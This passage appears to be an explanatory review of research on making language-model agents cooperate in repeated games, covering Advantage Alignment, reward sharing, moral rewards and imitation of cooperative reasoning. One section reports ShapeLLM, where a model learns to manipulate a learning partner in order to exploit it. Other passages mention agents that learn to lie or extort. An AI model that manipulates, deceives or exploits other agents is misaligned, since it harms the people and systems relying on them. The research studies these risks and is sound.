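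Suppose the partner's move in an earlier round helped agent 1, and agent 1 wants the partner to repeat it. If agent 1 treats the partner well now, the partner's total payoff from that move rises, and the partner learns to make it more often. If the move hurt agent 1, agent 1 should treat the partner badly now so that the partner learns to make it less often. In the trust game, a trustee who has received a large transfer should return a good share of it, because this teaches the investor that large transfers increase the investor's payoff.

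Turning this into a training rule requires a measure of how good an action was for each player. An advantage is the difference between how well an action turns out for a player and how well that player does on average from the same position. Call the two players' advantages in the current round *A*₁ and *A*₂, and let *S* summarise how things have gone for agent 1 so far:

*S* = γ × (*A*₁ one round ago) + γ² × (*A*₁ two rounds ago) + …

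The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes recent rounds count for more. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives agent 1's action a weight of *A*₁. Advantage Alignment gives it a weight of

*A*₁ + βγ × *A*₂ × *S*,

where β sets the strength of the extra term. Training makes an action more likely if its weight is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose β = 1, γ = 0.9, and defecting now gives agent 1 an advantage of +1 and its partner −1. If agent 1 had an advantage of +2 in the only earlier round, *S* is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The extra term is then 0.9 × (−1) × 1.8 = −1.62, so the total weight on defecting is 1 − 1.62 = −0.62. If the earlier advantage was −2, the extra term is +1.62 and the total weight is 2.62. The table also shows cooperation, assuming it reverses both players' advantages.

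| Agent 1's earlier advantage | Weight on defecting | Weight on cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | −0.62 | +0.62 |
| −2 | +2.62 | −2.62 |

Training now discourages defection against a partner who has been good to agent 1 and strongly encourages it against one who hasn't. Ordinary training would give defecting a weight of +1 in both cases.

Rewarding agent 1 with the sum of both payoffs would give defecting a weight of *A*₁ + *A*₂, which is 0 here, again whatever happened before. In many dilemmas, defecting costs the partner more than it gains the defector, so the weight would be negative even against a partner who always defects. An agent that learns from summed rewards therefore has little reason to retaliate. (A trainer can also count the partner's payoff at less than full weight, which the next section takes up.)

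The strength of the extra term, β, affects whether training discourages defection. With β = 0.5, the weight on defecting after an earlier advantage of +2 would be 0.19, so training would still slightly encourage it. Piche and colleagues used values from 0.5 to 2, depending on the game. They found that when β was too large, agents could increase the extra term by doing badly themselves. If *S* and *A*₂ are both negative, their product is positive, so an action that hurts the partner gets a high weight.

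Duque and colleagues proved that the extra term in Advantage Alignment vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. Two players who always defect are at such an equilibrium, so the method won't move them away from it.

In small networks, Advantage Alignment produced play very close to tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. It was also tested in a version of the apple-harvesting game from the previous section, where five trained agents shared the apples with two exploiters. The trained agents scored 1.63 on average, on a scale where random play scores 0, and the best of the other methods scored 0.94. These scores come from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may have done worse. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) explains that with more than two players, the extra term adds up the advantages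 of all the others.

### How the trained agents did

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment in eight runs per game. To vary its partners in self-play, they had the agent face a stored older version of itself in half of the games, on average.

The table shows points per round in Trust-and-Split. "Greedy" agents learned from their own payoffs, and "summed-reward" agents learned from the total of both players' payoffs.

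| First agent | Second agent | First earns | Second earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed-reward | Summed-reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed-reward | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed-reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The summed-reward agents cooperate almost perfectly with each other, but greedy agents take advantage of them. A player who asked for ten coins with a winning hand and none with a losing one would average 25 points against a greedy partner. The summed-reward agents averaged only 17.5, so they must sometimes have asked for too little with a winning hand.

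Agents trained with Advantage Alignment give up some of the gains from cooperation in return for protection against greedy partners. They earn 26.2 against such partners, slightly less than the 27.5 they would earn by being greedy themselves. A greedy partner earns 30.0 against them, well below the 41.6 that each Advantage Alignment agent earns when two are paired.

A selfish agent should therefore learn to cooperate with these agents. When Piche and colleagues froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained new agents against them, rewarding the new agents only with their own payoffs, the new agents learned to cooperate. The same kind of reward had produced greed in self-play and lying against GPT-OSS-120B, so what a selfish model learns depends heavily on how its partner responds.

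The results in the other two games were similar. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with each other and lost little to a defector beyond the first round. In Split No-Comm, they earned 109.8 points a round with each other, compared with 82.5 for two greedy players and a maximum of about 128. Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the two splitting games, where it is harder to tell what counts as cooperation.

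The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered, and ran each version three times. The table shows what agents earned when they played each other.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No buffer of older versions | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No grouping of games | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
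| No Advantage Alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the extra term, the agents became greedy in every game, even though they still trained against older versions of themselves. The buffer mattered mainly in Split No-Comm, and the grouping mattered only in Trust-and-Split, where luck and free conversation make payoffs vary most.

Advantage Alignment often fails, too. Two of the eight runs turned greedy in Trust-and-Split, two stayed greedy in Split No-Comm, and one was unstable in the prisoner's dilemma. If the two greedy runs in Trust-and-Split earned 27.5 each, the other six averaged about 46, which is much closer to full cooperation than the overall average of 41.6. Piche and colleagues found that in the poor runs, the probabilities the model gave to its words when playing no longer matched those used in training, so the updates became unreliable and the agents often broke the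 required answer format.

Advantage Alignment also failed on Olmo3 7B, from the only other model family tested. In all three training runs on Trust-and-Split, which used the settings that had worked for Qwen, the model's choices became increasingly random after about 400 steps, and its answers turned into malformed text. Better settings might fix this, since none were tuned for Olmo. For now, the evidence that Advantage Alignment makes language models cooperate comes from a single family of small models in two-player games.

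A trainer also has to know both players' payoffs to calculate the weights, although the finished agent doesn't need to know them. Knowing them is easy in self-play but would be difficult with a partner from another company.

### Shaping a partner in order to exploit it

Opponent shaping means influencing what a partner learns, and the influence needn't benefit the partner. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, showed this with ShapeLLM, a method for teaching one language model to shape another. Both players were copies of Gemma-2-2b, a very small open model from Google.

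The two copies learn on different schedules. The ordinary learner updates after every game of 20 rounds, to increase its payoff in that game. The shaper updates only after five games, and its reward is its total payoff over all five, so it can be rewarded for doing something in the first game that makes its opponent easier to exploit in the fifth. It also sees a running count of each combination of moves.

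In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection and earned 1.00 each per round. The shaper earned 3.96 and its opponent 0.10. The opponent had learned to cooperate with a player that almost always defected, although mutual defection would have earned it ten times as much. The shaper first reduced its own cooperation sharply, then kept it high enough that the opponent continued to cooperate, and finally cut it almost to nothing. In Chicken, the shaper learned to drive straight and taught its opponent to swerve, earning 2.98 to the opponent's 1.01.

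The same method helped both players in Stag Hunt. Without a shaper, most pairs ended up hunting hares and averaged 1.30 each. With a shaper, both players hunted stag and earned about 3.96.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the shaper's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation paid it the most. The shaper then cooperated and taught its opponent to do the same, and the opponent earned 2.86. When they considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs instead, the stable outcome was for the shaper to cooperate and its opponent to defect. Piche and colleagues found the same weakness in their summed-reward agents.

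These experiments are narrow. The players could choose only between single-word moves, and the ordinary learner saw just the previous round, which made it hard to recognise a partner that was manipulating it. A larger model with a longer memory might resist such a partner. Still, the experiments show that a model can learn a bad strategy from a partner that has no access to its training. This is a risk for any model that keeps learning from its interactions with others.

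LOLA and Advantage Alignment show a milder version of the same behaviour. LOLA earned more than its naive partners, and Advantage Alignment agents scored 44.9 points in games with summed-reward agents, who scored 37.1. These methods lead to reciprocity when the partner can retaliate, but a shaper rewarded only with its own payoff has no incentive to avoid exploiting a partner who can't.

### Varied partners instead of a special rule

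Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that agents rewarded only with their own payoffs can learn to cooperate without a special rule for shaping their opponents' behavior. They trained small sequence models, which choose each move based on the game's history, on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and the rest against fixed strategies drawn at random, and it had to work out from the moves what kind of opponent it faced. With this mixture, the agents learned to cooperate with each other under a standard training method.

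When the agents trained only against another learner, they fell into mutual defection. The same happened when Weis and colleagues told them at the start of each game who the opponent was.

Their explanation is that varied opponents teach an agent to adapt during a game, and an agent that adapts can be manipulated. In a separate test, they froze one such agent and trained another against it. The new agent learned extortion, making the other player cooperate on unfair terms. But when two extortionists then trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, until both mostly cooperated. ShapeLLM's shaper faced no such pressure from its opponent, which may be why its exploitation lasted.

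If this works in language models, it would be simpler than Advantage Alignment, because a trainer would need only a varied set of opponents. Older copies of the model probably aren't varied enough, since Piche and colleagues' agents trained against such copies and still became greedy without the Advantage Alignment term. Weis and colleagues tested only small models in a single game, and a language model would also have to cope with partners who talk and lie.

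## What changes when the reward or the examples count the other player's interest?

The agents that Piche and colleagues trained on the sum of both players' payoffs cooperated almost perfectly with each other but lost heavily to greedy partners. A trainer can also make an agent take account of others by giving it a smaller share of their rewards, rewarding it for treating its partner decently, or having it imitate choices calculated from a formula that includes more than the agent's own payoff. Each of these methods has made agents more cooperative, but the agents differ in how well they cope with a partner who cheats.

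### Sharing rewards

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, have each agent keep a share *s* of what it earns and divide the rest equally among the other players. With *n* players, each agent's reward becomes

*s* × (its own earnings) + (1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1) × (the others' total earnings).

An agent with *s* = 1 is selfish. At *s* = 1/*n*, each agent's reward is the group's average earnings, so it is in effect rewarded for collective welfare. The self-interest level of a game is the largest *s* at which every agent still does best by cooperating.

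In a simple game, the level of sharing needed for cooperation can be calculated. In the first section's public goods game, a player who contributes one unit loses 0.6 and the other three gain 1.2 between them. If each player keeps a fraction *s* of its earnings and splits the rest equally among the others, the contributor loses 0.6*s* and gets back 1.2 × (1 − *s*)/3, so it gains by contributing if *s* is below 0.4. In that section's prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 0.5 and gives its partner 1.5, so it gains by cooperating if *s* is below 0.75. An agent that keeps half of its earnings would therefore cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and free-ride in the public goods game.

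Nobody can calculate the level for a game with thousands of moves, so Willis and colleagues estimated it by training small neural networks on three games from Melting Pot. Commons Harvest is the apple-gathering game from earlier sections, here with seven agents. In Clean Up, apples grow only while the river is clean enough, and agents can't pick apples while they are cleaning it. The researchers first trained the agents on their own earnings alone, then lowered *s* in steps. The table shows the group's total earnings, averaged over five training runs.

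| Share kept (*s*) | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

The estimated self-interest level is between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. At 0.29, an agent's own apple still counts two and a half times as much as an apple picked by any one other agent. The difference between the games may not be real, because the researchers rejected 0.29 in Clean Up on a p-value of 0.06. With the usual cut-off of 0.05, both games would have the same estimate.

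The level also marks only the best outcome that these agents learned to reach. In Commons Harvest, even the best groups of seven gathered fewer apples than one agent working alone.

In Clean Up, sharing made a division of labour possible, with one agent cleaning full-time, picking no apples and living on its share of the others' harvest. This works only if the others actually hand over part of their rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma with *s* = 0.7, a cooperator who meets a defector ends up with 0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.1, slightly more than the 0 it would get by defecting too. If rewards were shared only during training, the cooperator is left with −0.5. Willis and colleagues found the same weakness in Commons Harvest, where switching to a selfish policy always raised an agent's own reward, however many of the others limited their harvesting. As a remedy for overfishing, they suggest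 that fishing nations exchange part of their profits.

Sharing didn't help in the third game, Externality Mushrooms. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, and a green one gives 2 points split among all five agents. The game isn't a real dilemma, because even a selfish agent does better by eating green. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green gains later, when the others eat the new green ones.

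Agents that began training in a full group never discovered this, because the benefit arrived much later, and they ate almost only red. Agents that started alone and gained companions one at a time learned to eat green. When the researchers then made them share rewards, the group did slightly worse. Sharing rewards can remove a conflict of interest, but these agents had failed to learn what was good for them, like the GovSim groups that couldn't work out the limit.

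### Random and uncertain sharing

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) dealt with the exploitation problem by making the shares unpredictable. Baker argued against training agents that always cooperate, because they would meet their first defector only after deployment and nobody could predict how they would react.

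Baker, a researcher at OpenAI, drew new shares at random for every game. Each agent saw only a noisy estimate of the shares and a measure of the noise. An agent that doesn't know whether its partner is friendly has to judge by the partner's behaviour.

The agents, again small networks, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 90% chance of another round. Baker then tested them with no reward sharing. They cooperated with each other, while agents trained only on their own payoffs settled on mutual defection. The agents trained with sharing also defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. In a three-player version, agents that had only watched another player's games tended to defect against it if it had defected against others.

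Baker found that reciprocity never appeared when teammates always shared equally and every agent knew exactly how the rewards were shared. Piche and colleagues' summed-reward agents learned to be easy to exploit under similar conditions. Baker also found that, for reciprocity to appear, the agents had to play against older versions of themselves and have different information from each other. In a similar later result, Weis and colleagues' agents stopped cooperating once they were told who the opponent was.

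### Rewarding decent conduct

A reward can also depend on how an agent treats its partner. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tried this with Gemma2-2b, the very small Google model also used in the ShapeLLM experiments. The model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against either tit-for-tat or another learning model. Each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector got 4 and its partner 0. The model saw the payoffs and the previous round's moves, labelled "action1" and "action2", and had to answer without reasoning.

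The rule-based reward, which Tennant and colleagues call deontological, is a penalty of −ξ when the model defects against a partner who cooperated in the previous round, and zero otherwise. The welfare-based reward, which they call utilitarian, is the sum of both players' points. They also tried rewarding the model with its own points alone, and with its own points combined with the penalty.

The differences are easiest to see by comparing the model's reward for cooperating in a round with its reward for defecting, ignoring any effect on later rounds.

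| Reward | Partner cooperated last time | Partner defected last time |
|---|---|---|
| Own points | −1 | −1 |
| Rule | ξ | 0 |
| Both players' points | 2 | 2 |
| Own points and rule | ξ − 1 | −1 |

The welfare-based reward leaves the model free to retaliate but, like Piche and colleagues' summed reward, gives it no reason to. If ξ is larger than 1, the combined reward favours cooperating after the other player cooperates and defecting after the other player defects, as tit-for-tat does.

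Tennant and colleagues report that the model learned strategies that fit the moral rewards. They also rewarded it for its own points during the first half of training, then switched to a moral reward, and found that it could unlearn its selfish strategy. They use "unlearn" to mean that the model's priorities changed without it losing knowledge. Presumably, rewarding it for its own points again could change those priorities back.

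They also found that some of the moral strategies carried over to several other matrix games, which a small payoff table describes completely. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training was long and that the test games were too similar to the training game to show that the model had learned anything general. The objection is fair, because every matrix game has a short list of moves and a table of points, so doing well on a new one is little evidence of what the model would do with a customer's deposit.

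The prompt also makes the result harder to interpret, because it asked which move would achieve the highest possible score even when the reward was for something else. The model may have learned to prioritize the rule over its instructions, or only to ignore that part of the prompt.

### Calculating the right answer

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used a formula to calculate examples for supervised fine-tuning. They produced two versions of GPT-4o, one selfish and one moral, with 400 examples each. The formula gives each strategy the value

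(1 − κ) × *A* + κ × *B*.

*A* is the average payoff the player expects the strategy to earn against ordinary people. *B* is the payoff it would earn if the other player used the same strategy. The weight κ is 0 for the selfish version and 0.5 for the moral one. The second term expresses Kant's idea that people should act only in ways they could want everyone to act.

The examples come from a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Each player has an even chance of going first and must decide in advance what to do in either role. To calculate *A*, Lu and colleagues used figures from an experiment by van Leeuwen and Alger, in which 112 people played and guessed how others would play. On average, the participants expected 33% of first movers to cooperate, 28% of second movers to answer cooperation with cooperation, and 11% to answer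 defection with cooperation. Lu and colleagues present these guesses as the actual rates, but the actual rates were 30%, 31% and 6%.

In one example, both players get 81 if they cooperate and 38 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the other gets 34.

A selfish second mover always defects, because defecting earns 90 instead of 81 if the first mover cooperated and 38 instead of 34 if the first mover defected. A selfish first mover cooperates, because the expected payoff is 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7 from defecting.

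Suppose that, when going second, the player instead matches the first mover's move. Its expected payoff as first mover is still 47.2. As second mover it is 0.33 × 81 + 0.67 × 38 = 52.2, so *A* is the average of the two, 49.7. Against a copy of itself, the player would always get 81. The table compares this strategy with three others.

| Going first | Going second | *A* (against people) | *B* (against a copy) | Value at κ = 0.5 |
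|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Defect | 51.2 | 62.0 | 56.6 |
| Cooperate | Match the first move | 49.7 | 81.0 | 65.3 |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 48.3 | 81.0 | 64.7 |
| Defect | Defect | 49.4 | 38.0 | 43.7 |

The moral answer is to match. In this example, any κ above about 0.07 gives the same answer, so a model can't learn from the example how much weight to put on the moral term.

The formula sometimes favors exploitation over cooperation. In one of the test games, mutual cooperation gives each player 45, while a lone defector gets 90 and its victim 10. When one copy of the agent exploits another, the two average 50, more than the 45 they would get by cooperating. The two strategies with the highest value are almost exactly tied, and under both of them one copy exploits the other. A variant of the moral model without cues about the agent's identity chose one of these strategies every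 time, defecting against cooperators and cooperating with defectors.

### Do the models follow the formula?

Lu and colleagues tested both versions on the sequential prisoner's dilemma, a trust game and an ultimatum game, with six sets of payoffs for each. In their trust game, the investor either invests or doesn't, and the trustee either returns a fixed sum or keeps everything. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers an equal or unequal split of 100 points, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get 10. The table shows how often people and models made each choice, in per cent.

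| | People | Original GPT-4o | Selfish version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates when going first | 30 | 97 | 100 | 98 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: returns cooperation | 31 | 98 | 0 | 89 |
| Trust game: invests | 44 | 97 | 100 | 99 |
| Trust game: returns money | 33 | 95 | 55 | 88 |
| Ultimatum game: offers an equal split | 51 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Ultimatum game: accepts an unequal split | 91 | 92 | 56 | 49 |

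The version trained to be selfish never returned cooperation, whereas the original GPT-4o always did, even when Lu and colleagues told it to care only about its own points.

But neither version follows its formula well outside the training game. A selfish trustee should never return money, but the selfish version returned it 55% of the time. It also returned the money more often when keeping it paid more (77% of the time when keeping it paid 90, and 33% when it paid 80). A selfish responder should accept 15 points when the alternative is 10, but the selfish version never did. A responder following the moral formula should also accept, but the moral version accepted only 2% of those offers.

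The selfish version had trouble even with the game it had trained on. It cooperated as first mover with all six sets of payoffs, but under the formula, with the beliefs about people used in training, it should have cooperated with only one. Lu and colleagues suspect that their choice of training examples caused this. They had mostly kept payoffs for which the selfish answer differed from other player types' answers, and in many of these a selfish first mover should cooperate. The model seems to have learned this common answer as well as, or instead of, the calculation behind it.

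Wording also affected how often the agents returned money. Without cues about the agent's identity, the selfish version did so 9% of the time instead of 55%, and the moral version 69% instead of 88%. Lu and colleagues describe the effect of these cues as limited, which is hard to accept given how far the selfish version's rate fell without them.

*MoralReason* criticises the 2025 version of this line of work for ignoring the model's reasoning and staying within games. Neither criticism applies to the 2026 paper, because its examples show the whole calculation and its tests go beyond games.

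### Self-driving cars and price wars

One of those tests repeats a study by Bonnefon and colleagues on self-driving cars. A car must either hit 20 pedestrians or swerve and kill its own passengers, and the respondent rates from 0 to 100 how likely it would be to buy a car that saves the most lives.

| Passengers | People | Original GPT-4o | Selfish version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent and a family member | 27 | 66 | 20 | 66 |
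| Respondent and a coworker | 37 | 71 | 88 | 67 |

Lu and colleagues see the moral version's steady answers as a sign of its Kantian principles. But the original GPT-4o gave almost the same answers, so they can't owe much to the training. The selfish version's answers did change, though not in a selfish direction. It expressed strong interest in buying a car that would kill it and a coworker, and it rated its interest in a car that protects its passengers at 1 out of 100 or less.

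In the other test, two copies of a model set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. If each seller maximizes only its own profit in the current round, both charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.93. One prompt stressed long-run profit, and the other also encouraged risky experiments and pointed out that undercutting a rival wins sales. The table shows the average price over the last 20 rounds of three runs.

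| Sellers | Long-run profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two original GPT-4o models | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Two selfish versions | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Two moral versions | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The moral sellers charged the least, which is good for their customers. Lu and colleagues consider this consistent with Kantian preferences, but the formula favours higher prices. Each seller earns about 22 a round if both charge 1.47 and about 34 if both charge 1.93, so a seller that chooses as if its rival would do the same should charge more than 1.47. The moral version may have learned a general tendency towards fairness in training, or it may just be slower to change its prices. There were only three runs per pairing, so the ranking could also change in a larger test.

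The fine-tuned model also scored 0.84 on a test of resistance to prompts designed to extract harmful answers, compared with 0.22 for GPT-4o. Nothing in the 400 game examples obviously explains so large a gain, so other researchers need to try to replicate the result.

### Cheats, payoffs and weights

An agent trained on a fixed share of others' rewards has the least protection against cheats. In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, cooperating changes the agent's mixed reward by 1.5 − 2*s*, whatever the partner does, so training with *s* below 0.75 favours cooperating even with a partner who always defects. Random shares taught Baker's agents to retaliate, and Tennant and colleagues' penalty still allows retaliation. Lu and colleagues' moral version usually defects in response to defection, but its training games last a single round, so it could not learn from them to stop investing in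 a partner who never repays.

Like Advantage Alignment, mixing rewards requires the trainer to know what every player earned. The rule-based reward needs only the partner's last move, although somebody has to decide which moves count as defection. The Kantian formula needs the player's own payoffs in each role and an estimate of how people behave. The formula works because the players can swap roles, but a courier and a customer can't, and it isn't clear what it would mean for the customer to do the same as the courier.

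The trainer also has to choose how much the other player counts. The self-interest level gives an upper limit on *s*, but that limit depends on the game. It is 0.75 in one simple game, 0.4 in another and about 0.3 in Commons Harvest. A penalty for betrayal has to be larger than the gain from betrayal, which is 1 point in Tennant and colleagues' game and 2 in the prisoner's dilemma that Piche and colleagues used. Lu and colleagues set κ to 0.5, five times the average that van Leeuwen and Alger estimated for people.

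None of these weights covers people outside the game. A trainer who rewarded the two sellers with their combined profit would teach them to charge 1.93, because that sum doesn't include their customers' losses.

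## Does imitating cooperative play carry over to other games?

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned models on short calculations for a single kind of game, and the models often departed from the formula outside that game. Other researchers have trained models to imitate richer records, which include the players' reasoning and conversation, and have selected records where the play was good in some respect. If a model learns a general habit of cooperating from such records, it should keep the habit when the game changes.

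### Learning from above-average games

An early attempt used a negotiation game called Deal or No Deal. Two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls, and each has private values for the items. They exchange messages, then each privately submits a list of the items it wants. If the lists are compatible, each player scores the value of its items, up to 10. Otherwise, both get nothing.

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, had two copies of GPT-3.5 play 500 of these games. They then fine-tuned the model on the records of players who had scored above average, and repeated the process up to ten times. A player's score was its own points in one version and the sum of both players' points in another. The table shows average scores before training and the best averages afterwards.

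| Score | With a copy, before | With a copy, after | With people, before | With people, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Both players' points | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |

The gain carried over to human partners, even though GPT-3.5 had trained only with copies of itself. But it hadn't become a better negotiator. Before training, only 7% of its games against itself ended in a deal, because it invented items or submitted lists that contradicted what it had just agreed to. The average score at that stage was so low that a player with a single point passed the filter, so the first round of training taught the model to close deals, whether or not the terms were good.

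After ten rounds of training on its own points, the model reached a deal in 96% of its games against itself. Its scores against people rose too, but only because more games ended in a deal. Among games with a deal, the correlation between training and score was −0.04. So a model can do far better with new partners just by following the rules, without bargaining more skilfully.

### Imitating thoughts about the future

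Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Curse* that cooperation fell in 18 of 28 pairings of model and game when players could see more past rounds. In the pairings where cooperation held up, models wrote more about long-term benefits. To test whether such reasoning causes cooperation or only accompanies it, the researchers trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to imitate that reasoning.

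The examples came from reasoning that six models wrote while playing a three-player public goods game. A larger model scored 12,000 of these passages from 0 to 10 on attention to the future, logic, and use of the particular game's history. Liu and colleagues kept passages that scored at least 9, 9 and 7, respectively. From these, they kept only passages with more words about the future than about reacting to the past, and thinned out near-copies, which left 1,843.

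Copies of the fine-tuned model then played each other in the public goods game and in three games it hadn't trained on. One of these was the Traveler's Dilemma, in which each player claims an amount and whoever claims less gets a bonus at the other's expense. Each player is tempted to undercut the other slightly, and claiming the maximum counts as cooperation. The table shows the models' cooperation rates (%) when they could see the last 2 or the last 80 rounds.

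| Game | Original, 2 rounds | Original, 80 rounds | Fine-tuned, 2 rounds | Fine-tuned, 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods (trained) | 74.9 | 50.3 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 96.9 | 85.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Trust game | 37.8 | 34.8 | 92.1 | 100.0 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 25.2 | 16.6 | 71.0 | 95.9 |

With 80 rounds visible, the gains range from 14.7 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma to 79.3 in the Traveler's Dilemma. Resistance to long histories explains little of this, because training made the model more cooperative with short histories too. In the trust game, the original model cooperated only 3 points less with 80 rounds visible than with 2, but training raised its cooperation by 54 points with 2 rounds visible and by 65 with 80.

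Liu and colleagues chose passages for their style, without regard to the move that followed, but 98% of the 1,843 chosen passages ended in cooperation. The seven models in their main experiment cooperated about half the time in this game with 80 rounds visible. Selecting for talk about the future had therefore also selected for cooperation. A model that had learned only to cooperate in games like this one would produce the same table.

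Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their design reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. They could separate style from action by training one model on forward-looking passages, half of which end in defection (for example, because the partner never cooperates), and another on cooperative moves with no talk of the future.

A model that had only learned to write "A0" would do well in the trust game, because "A0" was the cooperative move both there and in every training example. The prisoner's dilemma used other names for the moves, but the original model already cooperated 85% of the time in that game. The best evidence that cooperation carries over is therefore the Traveler's Dilemma, where the cooperative move was "A3", so learning to write "A0" can't explain the result. This result is also the least stable. With 5, 20 or 40 rounds visible, one or two of the eight runs collapsed into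 low claims.

A more cooperative history could also have helped, since copies that cooperate early on see a record full of cooperation later. This seems to be a small part of the explanation in the trust game. When Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented cooperation, the original Mistral-7B cooperated 45% of the time, compared with 100% for the fine-tuned model.

In another of their tests, the original model was told to answer without any reasoning, and it cooperated in every round of the public goods game with 80 rounds visible. This leaves it unclear whether the fine-tuning taught the model to look ahead or just displaced the reasoning that had been leading it to defect.

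Liu and colleagues didn't fine-tune a comparison model on text unrelated to games. Such a comparison matters because ordinary training can also change how a model plays. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, compared seven families of open models before and after their developers trained them on example answers to general requests. In one version of the public goods game, average cooperation fell from 57% to 34% after this training. Mistral-7B's gains were in the opposite direction, so unrelated fine-tuning is an unlikely cause, but only a comparison model could rule it out.

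### One trained agent in a team of five

*You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a trained agent can make its untrained teammates more cooperative. It uses the Red-Black Game, a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one team defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. The game has ten rounds, and points count triple in round 5, fivefold in round 8 and tenfold in round 10. Before each move, teammates speak in turn and then decide by majority vote.

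The training data came from Kimi-K2, a large open model, which played 10,000 of these games against opponents ranging from constant cooperators to constant defectors. It then wrote example speeches for selected moments in the games. Its instructions were to discuss everyone's welfare, answer teammates' arguments, stay cooperative even after being exploited, and always end with a vote to cooperate. Hsing and colleagues filtered out examples with retaliatory reasoning and fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3-14B on the rest. Because every example ended in a vote to cooperate, this experiment can't separate the effect of training on the reasoning from the effect of training on the action either.

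They tested the agents in three versions of the game that weren't in the training data: a trade war, a dispute over computing resources, and an abstract version with no story. The table shows how often teams cooperated, in per cent. In the last column, the fine-tuned agents had trained on general reasoning problems instead of cooperative speeches.

| Fine-tuned agents in the team | Trained on cooperative speeches | Trained on unrelated problems |
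|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 62 | 41 |
| 2 | 82 | 35 |
| 3 | 89 | 30 |
| 4 | 98 | 29 |
| 5 | 96 | 31 |

One agent trained on cooperative speeches raised cooperation from 24.8% to 62.2%, although it had only one vote in five. But one agent trained on unrelated problems also raised it, to 41%, so some of the first agent's effect may come from fine-tuning of any kind, or from chance. The difference between full teams is much clearer. Five agents trained on cooperative speeches cooperated 96% of the time, compared with 31% for five trained on unrelated problems.

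The effect of a single trained agent also depends heavily on the story. In a smaller test, one trained agent raised cooperation from 38% to 80% in the dispute over computing resources, but only from 32% to 36% in the trade war. The trade-war briefing includes advice to act first and the line "Don't be the sucker at this table." In teams of ten, one trained agent raised cooperation to at least 98% in both stories. Hsing and colleagues suggest that arguments spread further in a large team because everyone hears them and persuaded players repeat them.

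Trained Qwen agents also made other models more cooperative. On average over the three versions, a single trained agent raised cooperation from 65% to 92% among Llama-3.1-8B agents and from 41% to 66% among Mistral-Small agents. But an untrained Gemini-3.1-Pro agent with a prompt that encouraged cooperation raised it more than the trained Qwen agent did.

### Did the arguments make the difference?

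Hsing and colleagues attribute the change to persuasion. In teams with one trained agent, untrained teammates switched to cooperation 61 times after hearing the discussion and away from cooperation 28 times. In another test, the trained agent could announce its vote but give no reasons. Cooperation then reached only 38%, compared with 62% when the agent could argue.

Teams with three or four muted agents had a reported cooperation rate of only 50%, and the two sides' combined score was zero. This is puzzling because three trained agents are a majority, so if all three vote to cooperate, the team cooperates whatever the other two do.

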